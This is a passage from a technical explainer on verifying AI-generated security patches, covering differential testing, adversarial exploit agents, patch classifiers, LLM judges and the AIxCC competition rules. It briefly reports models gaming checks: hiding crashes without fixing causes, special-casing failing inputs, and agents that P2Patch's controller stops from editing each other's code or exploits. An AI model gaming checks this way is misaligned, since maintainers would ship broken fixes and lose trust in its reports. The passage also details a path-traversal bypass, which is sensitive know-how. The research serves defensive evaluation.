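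A fuzzer that checks only for crashes can't detect wrong output. In a blog post on AI patching, Meta gives the example of a function that copies its input into an eight-byte buffer and prints it. The suggested patch copies at most seven characters. This stops the overflow, so such a fuzzer would find nothing wrong, but the function now silently drops the rest of the input. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the program is for.

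### Comparing with the developers' fix

The same post introduces AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing. It evaluates patches in three stages:

1. The patched program must build, and the original crashing input must no longer crash it.
2. It must survive ten minutes of fuzzing with the harness that found the flaw. Meta kept only vulnerabilities whose official fix survives fuzzing, so a new crash points to a problem with the generated patch.
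3. It must behave like the version with the developers' fix. This kind of comparison is called differential testing. A debugger runs both versions on inputs from the fuzzer, stops them at a function that calls the patched code, and compares arguments, return values and local variables.

Meta tested several models on an easier subset of 113 vulnerabilities, each with its cause inside a single function. A simple repair program gave the model the functions listed in the crash report and prompted it to rewrite one. The program used only the first stage to decide whether to try again. With every model, about 60% of the vulnerabilities got a patch that passed the first stage, but only 5% to 11% got one that passed all three.

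For Llama 4 Maverick, security experts also examined the patches that had survived fuzzing:

| Stage | Patches remaining |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities attempted | 113 |
| Builds and stops the original crash | 73 |
| Survives ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Matches the developers' fix in differential testing | 12 |
| Judged correct by the experts | 5 |

(The post does not state outright that only 44 patches survived fuzzing, but 12 out of 113 is 11%, which fits the published range.)

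Of the 44 patches that survived fuzzing, 39 were wrong. Differential testing rejected 32 of these (82%) and none of the five correct ones. The hypothetical check at the start of this section had similar rates, but here 7 of the 12 remaining patches (58%) were still wrong because the batch contained so few correct patches. Five correct patches are also too few to tell how often differential testing rejects good ones. A true rejection rate of up to about half would be compatible with this result.

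The low success rates partly reflect the setting. The models are old, and the repair program neither ran regression tests nor let the model look for causes outside the crash report. The comparison also has limitations. It treats two versions as equal if both time out, and for some vulnerabilities the crashing input never reached the point of comparison in the developers' version.

Like a developer test, this comparison is available only for past vulnerabilities.

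### Comparing with the old program

The original program is always available for testing new code. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, used it to test 30 programs from searches like AlphaEvolve's, which try to improve a program that already works. Three search systems produced the programs, using two models each on five tasks, including ordering database transactions and assigning language models to graphics processors.

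Their tool, AIChilles, works in four steps:

1. It extracts the input parameters from the evaluator's code and asks a model to work out which values are valid. If the original program fails on a sample input, the tool revises these rules.
2. Four agents look for different kinds of regression: crashes, longer running times, higher memory use and worse results. Each agent changes the inputs to widen the gap between the two programs.
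3. The tool records how often each line of the evolved program runs, and favours inputs that produce a new pattern. Otherwise the agents would keep finding the same failure.
4. It groups the failures by the function that seems responsible, and counts each group as one weakness.

AIChilles found 49 weaknesses in the 30 programs: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 cases of worse results. One crash came from a program that spreads work by copying a model's components, called experts. The original program chose one expert to copy at a time, while the evolved version chose up to 20 at once from a list with no more entries than there were experts. With 8 experts and 288 copies to place, it tried to read a ninth entry from a list of eight.

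For the model-assignment task, the search took 2.4 hours of processor time and cost $8.95 in model calls. Random fuzzing and two other conventional methods each took about six hours of processor time and found fewer weaknesses. None of the three found any cases where the evolved program gave a worse result, because these usually required an unusual combination of several parameters.

*DeepDiff* (2026) applies the idea to security patches. It uses the original vulnerable program as a reference for behaviour, because the project's tests may never run the code that the patch changes. This can expose a disabled feature or a lost branch that no regression test covers.

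Someone has to decide which differences are regressions, because a correct security patch must change behaviour on the inputs that trigger the flaw and may also reject some malformed inputs that the old program accepted. Comparing the patched program with the old one also can't show that the patch removes the flaw, since a patch that does nothing would produce no differences.

### Attacking the patched program

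Some attacks never cause a crash, so ordinary fuzzing won't find them. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`. The two dots refer to the folder above, so the library would write the file outside the folder the user had chosen.

In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's full path starts with the path of the chosen folder. This blocks `../escape.txt`. But if the chosen folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the name `../target_EVIL/f` leads to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which starts with the same characters. The file passes the check but lands outside the folder. The maintainers fixed this in 2025 by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

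An exploit variant is an attack that reaches the same flaw with different input or by a different path. Researchers can write variants in advance, as in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), a benchmark of 116 repair tasks for software that uses language models. It supplements each PoC with exploits that have the same root cause. P2Patch instead designs its attacks for each new patch:

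1. One agent receives a description of the flaw and the code, and writes an exploit that works on the vulnerable program.
2. A second agent patches the program until the exploit fails.
3. The first agent attacks the patched program and looks for another exploit of the same vulnerability.
4. If it finds one, the second agent must block that too. The attacks continue for up to four rounds.
5. The system reruns all the exploits, checks for regressions and passes the patch to two human reviewers.

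A separate controlling program runs the exploits, so neither agent can declare its own success. It records each exploit as working, blocked or inconclusive. A failed build counts as inconclusive, so a patch can't "block" an exploit by breaking the build. The controlling program also undoes any changes the attacking agent makes to the product code or the patching agent makes to the exploits.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 runs, the attacker found a working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. It found 68 such exploits, and in four runs it was still finding new ones in the last round. With three other models, the share of runs with a successful second attack ranged from 31% to 47%. Some of the exploits may be the same attack in another form, because the system does not check for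 this.

The final patches were tested against separately written exploits that the agents never saw. Of these exploits, 324 fail against the official fix, while another 66, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities, still work.

| Repair method | Held-out exploits blocked, of those the official fix blocks | Held-out exploits blocked, of those the official fix leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One patch from the description | 78.1% | 42.1% |
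| Patching against the first exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| P2Patch with repeated attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

(Each figure is an average over vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability without an accepted patch counts as zero.)

Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks. The first exploit alone added little, and for one vulnerability it led to a worse fix. The agent given the exploit repaired only the path that the exploit used, while the agent without it repaired several paths.

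P2Patch cost $2.09 per vulnerability on average, compared with $0.45 for a single patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues did not test how well several independent patches would do for the same money. Without further exploits, however, there would be no obvious way to choose among those patches.

The exploits also showed that a single PoC is a weak check. Another repair tool, LoopRepair, tested each patch on one crashing input and reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Its patches blocked every held-out exploit in the first group for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities that could be scored.

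Attacking a patch does little to show whether it preserves ordinary behaviour. P2Patch relies on regression tests and the two reviewers to check this. With GPT-5.6-luna, the reviewers rejected 26 patches that had passed all the automated checks. Even when the attacker finds nothing, a more capable attacker or a longer search might still succeed.

### Evolving tests and patches together

A bug report sometimes contains enough information to serve as an oracle. *Evolutionary Testing for Program Repair* (Ruan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes EvoRepair, a tool that uses such reports to evolve tests alongside patches. EvoRepair is unrelated to the similarly named EvolRepair. It alternates between looking for patches that score better by passing the tests and looking for tests that make those patches fail.

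Their example is a Java function that calculates *d* / (*d* − 2). A user reported that it divides by zero when *d* is 2, which produces infinity. From the report, the researchers wrote a condition that the result must lie between zero and the largest ordinary number. In simplified form, the search then goes like this:

| Patch | Test that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Calculate the result only if another input, *p*, is above 0.5 | *d* = 2 and *p* = 0.6, which still gives infinity |
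| Divide by *d* − 1 instead | *d* = 1, which gives infinity |
| Return 1 if *d* is exactly 2 | *d* = 1, which gives −1 |
| Return 1 unless *d* is greater than 2 | None found |

The same condition applies to every new input, so no one had to calculate the right result for each one. But the condition is weak, because a patch that always returned 1 would satisfy it, and only the project's existing tests could reject that patch.

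Ruan and colleagues tried to write conditions for 59 bugs and succeeded for 39. Of the other 20, six had no report and 14 had reports that lacked the necessary information, often because they gave only one failing test and no general rule.

EvoRepair ran ten times on each of the 39 bugs, with a limit of two hours per run, and generated about 14,500 plausible patches. The new tests eliminated 69% of these, along with at least a third of the plausible patches from each of the other tools in the comparison. EvoRepair produced a correct patch for only 8 bugs, one more than ARJA, an older tool without the new tests. The main benefit was a shorter list to review, with at most 20 patches per bug instead of an average of more than 200.

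EvoRepair changed code with random edits and templates. A language model might write better candidate fixes, but people would still have to write the conditions or check the ones the model writes.

### Tests for competing readings of the code

A language model can also guess what a function is meant to do and write tests from that guess. If the guess is wrong, the model can write a wrong patch and a wrong test that the patch passes. Ye, Yang and colleagues try to reduce this risk by making the model consider several interpretations of the function's purpose (*Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent*, 2025).

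AdverIntent-Agent asks the model for a first reading of the code, then tells it to assume that reading is wrong and propose another, until it has three. It writes tests for each reading, with the same inputs but different expected outputs. It replaces any new reading that differs from the first on less than a third of the tests. Finally, it writes patches for each reading and runs the project's original tests on them.

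One example is a faulty function called `countUpper`, which should return 1 for the text `aBCdEf`. The model proposes three readings:

| Reading | `aBCdEf` | `AeioOU` |
|---|---|---|
| Count all uppercase vowels | 1 | 3 |
| Count uppercase vowels at even positions | 1 | 2 |
| Count all vowels at even positions | 2 | 3 |

Positions start at zero. The original test rules out the third reading but can't distinguish between the first two. The input `AeioOU` does, but someone still has to know whether the answer should be 3 or 2 (the second reading is correct). A maintainer can answer that without reading any code, which may be the most practical advantage of this method.

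With GPT-4o, AdverIntent-Agent correctly repaired 77 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J when it had to locate the fault within a given class. It found plausible patches for 135 bugs, but even with the additional tests, it had no correct patch for 43% of them. It generated 25,050 tests, but they led it to discard overfitted patches for only 12 bugs. GPT-4o marked 28.4% of the tests as doubtful.

Considering several readings probably helped more than the tests did. In a sample of 300 bugs, the first reading matched the developers' intention for 62.0%, and at least one of the three did for 81.7%. The number of correct repairs rose from 36 to 43. The percentages are uncertain because a model inferred the developers' intention from their patch and GPT-4o judged whether the readings matched it.

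The system used an average of 438,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per bug, mostly to write tests. Ye and colleagues tested it on ordinary Java bugs, so its value for vulnerabilities is unknown.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification is a precise, usually mathematical, description of what a program must do. For `get`, it could require that the function return `a[i]` if `i` is less than `n`, return −1 otherwise, and never read outside the array. A verification tool then tries to prove that the patched code meets these requirements for every possible input. None of the three overfitted patches would pass, and nobody would have to think of an input that makes them fail.

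Proving a program correct requires people to write a specification and, for larger programs, to help the tool complete the proof. Ruan and colleagues describe earlier work by Arcuri and Yao that, like EvoRepair, evolved tests and patches together, but needed a formal specification to supply the expected results. Few real projects have one, so EvoRepair uses bug reports instead.

A partial specification is easier to write. Proving that `get` never reads outside the array would show that the patch removes the vulnerability. But a function that always returns −1 would also meet this specification, so the maintainer would still need tests for ordinary behaviour. Even a complete specification can be wrong, in which case the proof only shows that the program matches the wrong specification.

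When a patch fails to meet a specification, some tools return an input that shows why, which the repair system can use to write the next patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues compare P2Patch to this process, though a completed proof, unlike a failed attack, covers every input.

### Searching against the new check

In the worked example at the start of this section, the new check reduced the false discovery rate in a fixed batch of patches from 40% to 12%. The result changes if the search uses the check to decide when to stop. The check rejects 35 patches, 32 of them wrong, so the search continues on those 35 bugs until each has another patch that passes.

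These bugs are mostly hard, so suppose that only a fifth of the new patches are correct. This is about the share that the hard bugs in the earlier invented collection would give after the check removed 80% of their wrong patches. The search then adds 7 correct patches and 28 wrong ones, which brings the total to 64 correct and 36 wrong and the false discovery rate back up to 36%. The check works as well as before, but the search has had more chances to find wrong patches that the check misses.

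Feedback can reduce the benefit further, because the model can add a special case for the input that its last patch failed on. Meta found that models more often hid a crash without fixing its cause when retrying in the same conversation. The 80% rejection rate came from patches written without seeing the check, so that rate may not hold for patches written in response to the check.

In P2Patch, every accepted patch had blocked all the exploits that the attacker found, but 22 of the 98 failed to stop at least one held-out exploit that the official fix blocks. The number of exploits blocked during the search therefore overstated how complete the patches were.

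Zhou and colleagues also used AIChilles during a search. They tested each candidate with 100 attempts to find a weakness. If any succeeded, they subtracted 100 points from the candidate's score and showed the model the input that exposed the weakness. When they had only warned the model about such weaknesses, the final program for each of the five tasks had at least one. When they used AIChilles during the search, it found none in the final programs. But because AIChilles had also guided the search, this result can't show whether the programs have weaknesses that it tends to miss.

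The scores changed too. Higher is better in this table:

| Task | Human program | Ordinary search | Search with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning models to processors | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Ordering transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Ordering table rows | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Copying model components | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |

On the first task, the 20% gain disappeared, and on the second, a 50% gain shrank to 4%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that robustness often reduces performance. In their results for copying model components, however, the score rose. On the fifth task, which involves data transfers between cloud services, the ordinary search had not improved on the human program.

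A strong check can still be worth using during the search. P2Patch's repeated attacks raised the share of held-out exploits blocked for some vulnerabilities and lowered it for none. But the final judgment should use a different kind of check that was not used during the search. For example, a maintainer could use new exploits to guide the search, then compare the patched program with the old one only after choosing a patch. A special case written to block one exploit would not help the patch pass that comparison.

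## Deciding which fix to accept

A search that continues past its first plausible patch may end with several patches that pass every executable check. Choosing well among them requires evidence beyond those checks, such as agreement between attempts or the judgment of someone who knows what the program is for. Even then, choosing can't produce a correct fix if all the patches are wrong.

### Voting and small changes

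In a vote over behaviour, a program runs all the accepted patches on new inputs, groups those with the same outputs, and picks one from the largest group. Nobody has to know the right outputs. Suppose a search returns six patches for the `get` function, and the program runs them on two new calls:

| Patches | Position 1 of a three-element array | Position 4 of a four-element array |
|---|---|---|
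| `i >= n` (twice) and `!(i < n)` | 20 | −1 |
| `i > 0`, with and without a check for empty arrays | −1 | −1 |
| A special case for position 3 of a three-element array | 20 | Out-of-bounds read |

The correct behaviour wins with three votes, although one of the three patches has different text. This works when correct patches behave alike and wrong ones fail in different ways. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a bug, more votes make that mistake more likely to win.

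The reason for choosing the smallest change is that a patch should have fewer chances to break something if it changes less. But deleting a safety check is often the smallest change available, and `i > 0` is shorter than `i >= n` whichever condition is correct.

### Combining candidates

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, compared several ways of choosing from a fixed set of patches. For SWE-bench Verified, they used patches from six repair systems, and for SWE-bench Multilingual, patches from seven. For Defects4J, they used ten attempts per bug by a single model. The table shows how many bugs got a patch that passed the benchmark's tests:

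| Method | Verified (500 bugs) | Multilingual (300 bugs) | Defects4J (371 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, on average | 388 | 212 | 47 |
| Smallest change | 382 | 209 | 62 |
| Most common identical patch | 384 | 217 | 74 |
| Most common identical patch among those that pass regression tests | 392 | 222 | 84 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 | 219 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro chooses a patch | 396 | 214 | 74 |
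| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a final patch from the candidates | 317 | 183 | 40 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 | 87 |

On both SWE-bench sets, choosing the smallest change did worse than choosing at random, and letting DeepSeek write the final patch did worst of all. On Verified, 96 of DeepSeek's 500 patches were too malformed to apply to the code.

PatchFusion is Yang and colleagues' own method. It counts identical patches, groups patches that edit the same files and names, and picks a representative from the strongest group. It then tries to rebuild that patch using only edits that also occur in other candidates. It needs no test results or model calls, and the decision takes about three milliseconds.

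PatchFusion fixed a Django bug that none of the six candidates solved. When Django opened a database shell, it could start the shell with no environment variables instead of passing on its own. The fix needs the expression `env or None` in two places. This turns an empty `env` into `None`, which makes the new process inherit the variables. Each of the two edits appeared in three of the candidates, and PatchFusion combined them.

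Only eight of the successful patches on the two SWE-bench sets were new combinations, and without the fusion step the method would still have solved 421, 230 and 78 bugs. Most of its advantage therefore came from choosing well. Before fusion, it missed 55 SWE-bench bugs for which a successful patch was available. In 42 of these, it had found the right group of patches but picked the wrong patch from it. Agreement seems to be a better guide to where to make a change than to the details of the change.

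Most of the methods in the experiment chose from sets that still contained patches failing the tests, so part of their success may have come from avoiding patches that a maintainer would already have removed. Yang and colleagues give no result for PatchFusion on patches that had passed the regression tests. A combined patch is a new program, so it must go through all the checks again.

### Trained classifiers

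A patch-correctness classifier predicts from the code whether a patch is correct. It adds evidence of how closely the patch resembles patches that people have labelled.

ComPass, by Zhang and colleagues, is a recent example built on BERT, a small language model. The researchers first rewrite 485,106 pieces of Java code using 18 rules that preserve meaning, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They train the model to represent equivalent versions by similar lists of numbers and different pieces of code by dissimilar ones. The model then learns from labelled patches, comparing the code before and after each change.

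ComPass correctly classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches for Defects4J bugs. It flagged 88.69% of the overfitted patches, and 87.50% of the patches it flagged were overfitted. In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 classifiers on a benchmark of the same size. Their best single code representation, a graph, reached an accuracy of about 84%.

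ComPass's data set contains 1,169 correct patches and 1,105 overfitted ones. The two groups are close in size only because Zhang and colleagues included 965 patches written by human developers. Without those, about 84% would be overfitted. ComPass may have learned partly to distinguish human patches from generated ones, which would not help anyone choosing between generated patches. When all the labelled training patches came from other projects, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 81%.

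It can also accept a patch that does nothing useful. One patch that ComPass classified as correct added a check for a missing value, but the check could never take effect because an earlier line already handled that case.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer for 88% of correct patches and 88% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is then 88% on any collection, but its usefulness depends on how many of the patches are wrong:

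| Wrong patches among 1,000 | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are wrong | Correct patches rejected | Share of rejected patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 440 | 60 | 12% | 60 | 12% |
| 900 | 88 | 108 | 55% | 12 | 1% |
| 50 | 836 | 6 | 0.7% | 114 | 72% |

If 900 of 1,000 patches are wrong, more than half of those the classifier accepts are still wrong, and rejecting every patch would be more accurate than using the classifier, at 90%. If only 50 are wrong, accepting every patch would be 95% accurate.

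The classifier can still be useful in the last case. It removes 44 wrong patches but also 114 correct ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong patch does more than 2.6 times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. Anyone considering a classifier should therefore measure both error rates on patches from their own search, after the ordinary checks, and weigh them using the same estimates of harm and benefit as when deciding how long to search.

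### Overfitting detectors compared with chance

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on correct and incorrect patches in the proportions that repair tools produce. One data set has 819 patches from ten older tools, 129 of them correct. The other has 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair, 63 of them correct. Two detectors analyse the code, two run the program for further evidence, and two are learned models. Williams and colleagues left one detector out of most comparisons because it failed on more than half of the larger data set.

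The most accurate detector, LLM4PatchCorrect, classified 80% of the older tools' patches correctly, whereas rejecting every patch would have been correct for 84%. Only 40% of the patches LLM4PatchCorrect accepted were correct, and it rejected more than half of the correct ones. Invalidator, which runs extra tests, accepted 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the overfitted ones.

Williams and colleagues then asked how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one. If *K* of *N* patches are correct, reading *n* of them at random finds at least one correct patch with probability

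1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three correct patches among ten, reading six gives a 97% chance. (The other baseline labels patches at random, calling at least half of them overfitted.)

The older tools had produced a correct patch for 45 bugs. For 71% to 96% of these bugs, depending on the detector, a reviewer picking patches at random would have a 95% chance of finding a correct one without reading more patches than a reviewer using the detector. According to the paper's abstract, random selection "outperforms" the detectors in these cases, but the count includes ties. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so even a perfect detector could only have tied.

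The comparison also puts the detectors at a disadvantage relative to random reading. For a detector, Williams and colleagues count all the wrong patches it accepts plus one, as if the developer read every wrong patch first. One bug had 8 correct patches and 21 overfitted ones. Invalidator accepted all 21 overfitted patches, so its count was 22, while random reading of the whole set required reading only 8 patches. If Invalidator also accepted the 8 correct patches, its output was the whole set, and a developer reading it in random order would also have needed to read only 8.

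The detectors still did poorly by measures that avoid this problem. On RepairLLaMA's patches, none did significantly better than chance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error. But LLM4PatchCorrect uses StarCoder-7B, a small model far behind current ones, so these results do not show how well a current model would judge patches.

For more than half of the bugs, reading at most three random patches gave an 85% chance of seeing a correct one. This is encouraging for human review only if developers can recognize a correct patch when they see it, and experienced developers often disagree about whether a patch is correct.

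### Judges with the same blind spot

A language-model judge can read the bug report and the manual along with the patch, and give reasons that a person can check. The evidence that such judges are useful for choosing a fix is thin. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only slightly better than random choice on the SWE-bench sets. Zhang and colleagues compared ComPass with GPT-3.5, which reached 62% accuracy. However, their prompt asked for a field called `is_overfitting` and told the model to set it to 0 for an overfitted patch and 1 for a genuine one, the reverse of what the name implies. That could confuse any model, so the result is weak evidence of how well models can judge patches.

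More judges help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose half the patches are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. A patch it accepts has 3 to 1 odds of being correct, or a 75% chance. If a second judge has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, a patch that both accept has 9 to 1 odds of being correct, or a 90% chance.

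Now suppose both judges tend to miss the same flaws. Among patches the first judge accepted, the second accepts 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by only 0.95 / 0.80, which brings them to about 3.6 to 1, or a 78% probability. If the second judge always agreed with the first, its approval would not change the odds.

The patch for PHP's `range` shows how a writer and a judge could both miss the same error. A model that lacks information about what the manual allows may write a patch that throws an error, then approve it for the same reason. Using another model that lacks the same information would not help much. Giving the judge the manual, or running the call and checking its output, would add evidence that the writer didn't have.

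Detectors that work differently can still catch the same wrong patches. Williams and colleagues found that the learned detectors caught nearly all the overfitted patches that the detectors running the program caught. Adding a detector that runs the program to a learned one would therefore have removed few additional wrong patches.

### How working systems decide

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked on 53 software projects for about 143 hours (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task.

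The AIxCC scoring guide (2025) awards up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for a proof of vulnerability (PoV), with late submissions earning as little as half. To score, a patch had to pass the functionality tests and stop every PoV for the vulnerability, including those from the organizers and all other teams. The organizers ran this check after the deadline, so the other teams' PoVs served as held-out tests. Trail of Bits, a finalist, explains in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rewards patches that address the root cause instead of filtering one input.

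Failing the functionality tests did not count against a team's accuracy, and teams could revise a patch based on the results. These tests could therefore serve as visible tests.

The rules also prohibited patches that hide a flaw without fixing it. For example, teams could not repair a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, by removing every call that releases memory. They also could not move the faulty code into a separate process so that the crash detector would miss it. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a vulnerability-repair system, reports that the organizers validated patches by hand after the competition.

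To discourage guessing, AIxCC multiplied each team's score for a project by

1 − (1 − *r*)^4

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost only 6% of its score, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Suppose a team has four accurate submissions worth 16 points. Adding a wrong patch would cost it less than 0.03 points, while a correct one could earn 6, so a patch with a 1% chance of being correct would be worth submitting. That may suit a competition meant to encourage new techniques, but a maintainer who used the same rule would accept far too many wrong patches.

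APR-Comp, a competition for general program repair, also lets teams submit tests that invalidate each other's patches, after it runs its own public and private tests.

CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind (2025), sends a patch to human reviewers only if automatic checks indicate that it fixes the root cause, works correctly, causes no regressions and follows the project's style. SecurityBrief describes the same process in its report on Google Cloud's launch of the product. Filtering patches this way saves reviewers' time, but automatic checks can't guarantee that a patch fixes the root cause, so reviewers still need to examine that themselves.

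The Hacker News (2025) quotes two DeepMind researchers as saying the project had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software in six months. Estimating an error rate would also require knowing how many patches reviewers rejected and how many later proved faulty.

### Reviewing a security patch

A reviewer may know what users depend on and how attackers reach the program, even if no test or document records it. The following procedure uses that knowledge, with the generated patch for PHP's `range` as an example:

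1. State the root cause in a sentence or two before reading any explanation that comes with the patch. For `range`, the cause is that PHP adds the endpoints' type tags to decide whether both are strings, and a float and a digit string can have the same sum as two strings. "PHP reads a bad address" only describes the symptom.

2. Explain why the change removes the cause. Follow the PoC through the patched code line by line. The generated patch fails this step because it keeps the faulty check and only adds an error after it.

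3. Look for other paths to the same flaw. Search for copies of the faulty code and for other callers of the function, and try an attack that differs from the PoC. In plexus-utils, asking which other folders have names starting with `/tmp/x/target` would have exposed the incomplete fix. This step can also expose fragile patches like those in 1Password's study.

4. Check the specification. Use the manual, the interface description or the file format to work out the right result for the PoC and some ordinary inputs, then run the patched program. The PHP manual calls for ten numbers where the generated patch gives an error.

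5. Accept the patch, return it or abstain. Accept it if the explanation holds and the searches and checks reveal no problem. Return it if there is a specific fault, with an input that shows it. Abstain if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, for example because no document says what the program should do, and ask someone who knows the project. An abstention leaves the bug open.

The reviewer should return the generated patch for `range`, giving the call and its expected output. If the search then revises the patch, the next review needs new inputs.

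### Shipping a temporary fix

A patch that treats only the symptom can still be worth shipping if attackers are using the flaw and a proper fix will take time. It needs to stop the known attacks, and users must be able to manage without whatever it disables. The main danger is that people will mistake it for a complete fix and stop working on the bug.

These considerations can be written as a rule. Ship the temporary fix if

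(*a* − *f*) × *d* > *r* × *h*

where *a* is the harm per day from the attacks it blocks, *f* is the harm per day from the functions it breaks, and *d* is the number of days until a proper fix could be ready. On the other side, *r* is the chance that the temporary fix causes people to abandon the proper one, and *h* is the harm that would follow.

Suppose the attacks do 10 units of harm a day, losing the functions that the temporary fix disables does 2, and a proper fix will take five days. The temporary fix then prevents a net 40 units of harm. But if shipping it creates a 10% chance that the proper fix is abandoned, which would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 50 units and the temporary fix isn't worth shipping. If a clear label reduces that chance to 2%, the expected harm falls to 10 units and the temporary fix is worth shipping.

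The label should appear in the code, the release notes and the bug report, and call the change a mitigation, not a fix. It should list the attacks the change blocks, the functions the change disables and the paths that may remain open. The bug report should stay open, with a named person responsible for the proper fix and a date for reviewing progress. Any test the mitigation fails should stay in the test suite as a known failure, to help check the replacement.
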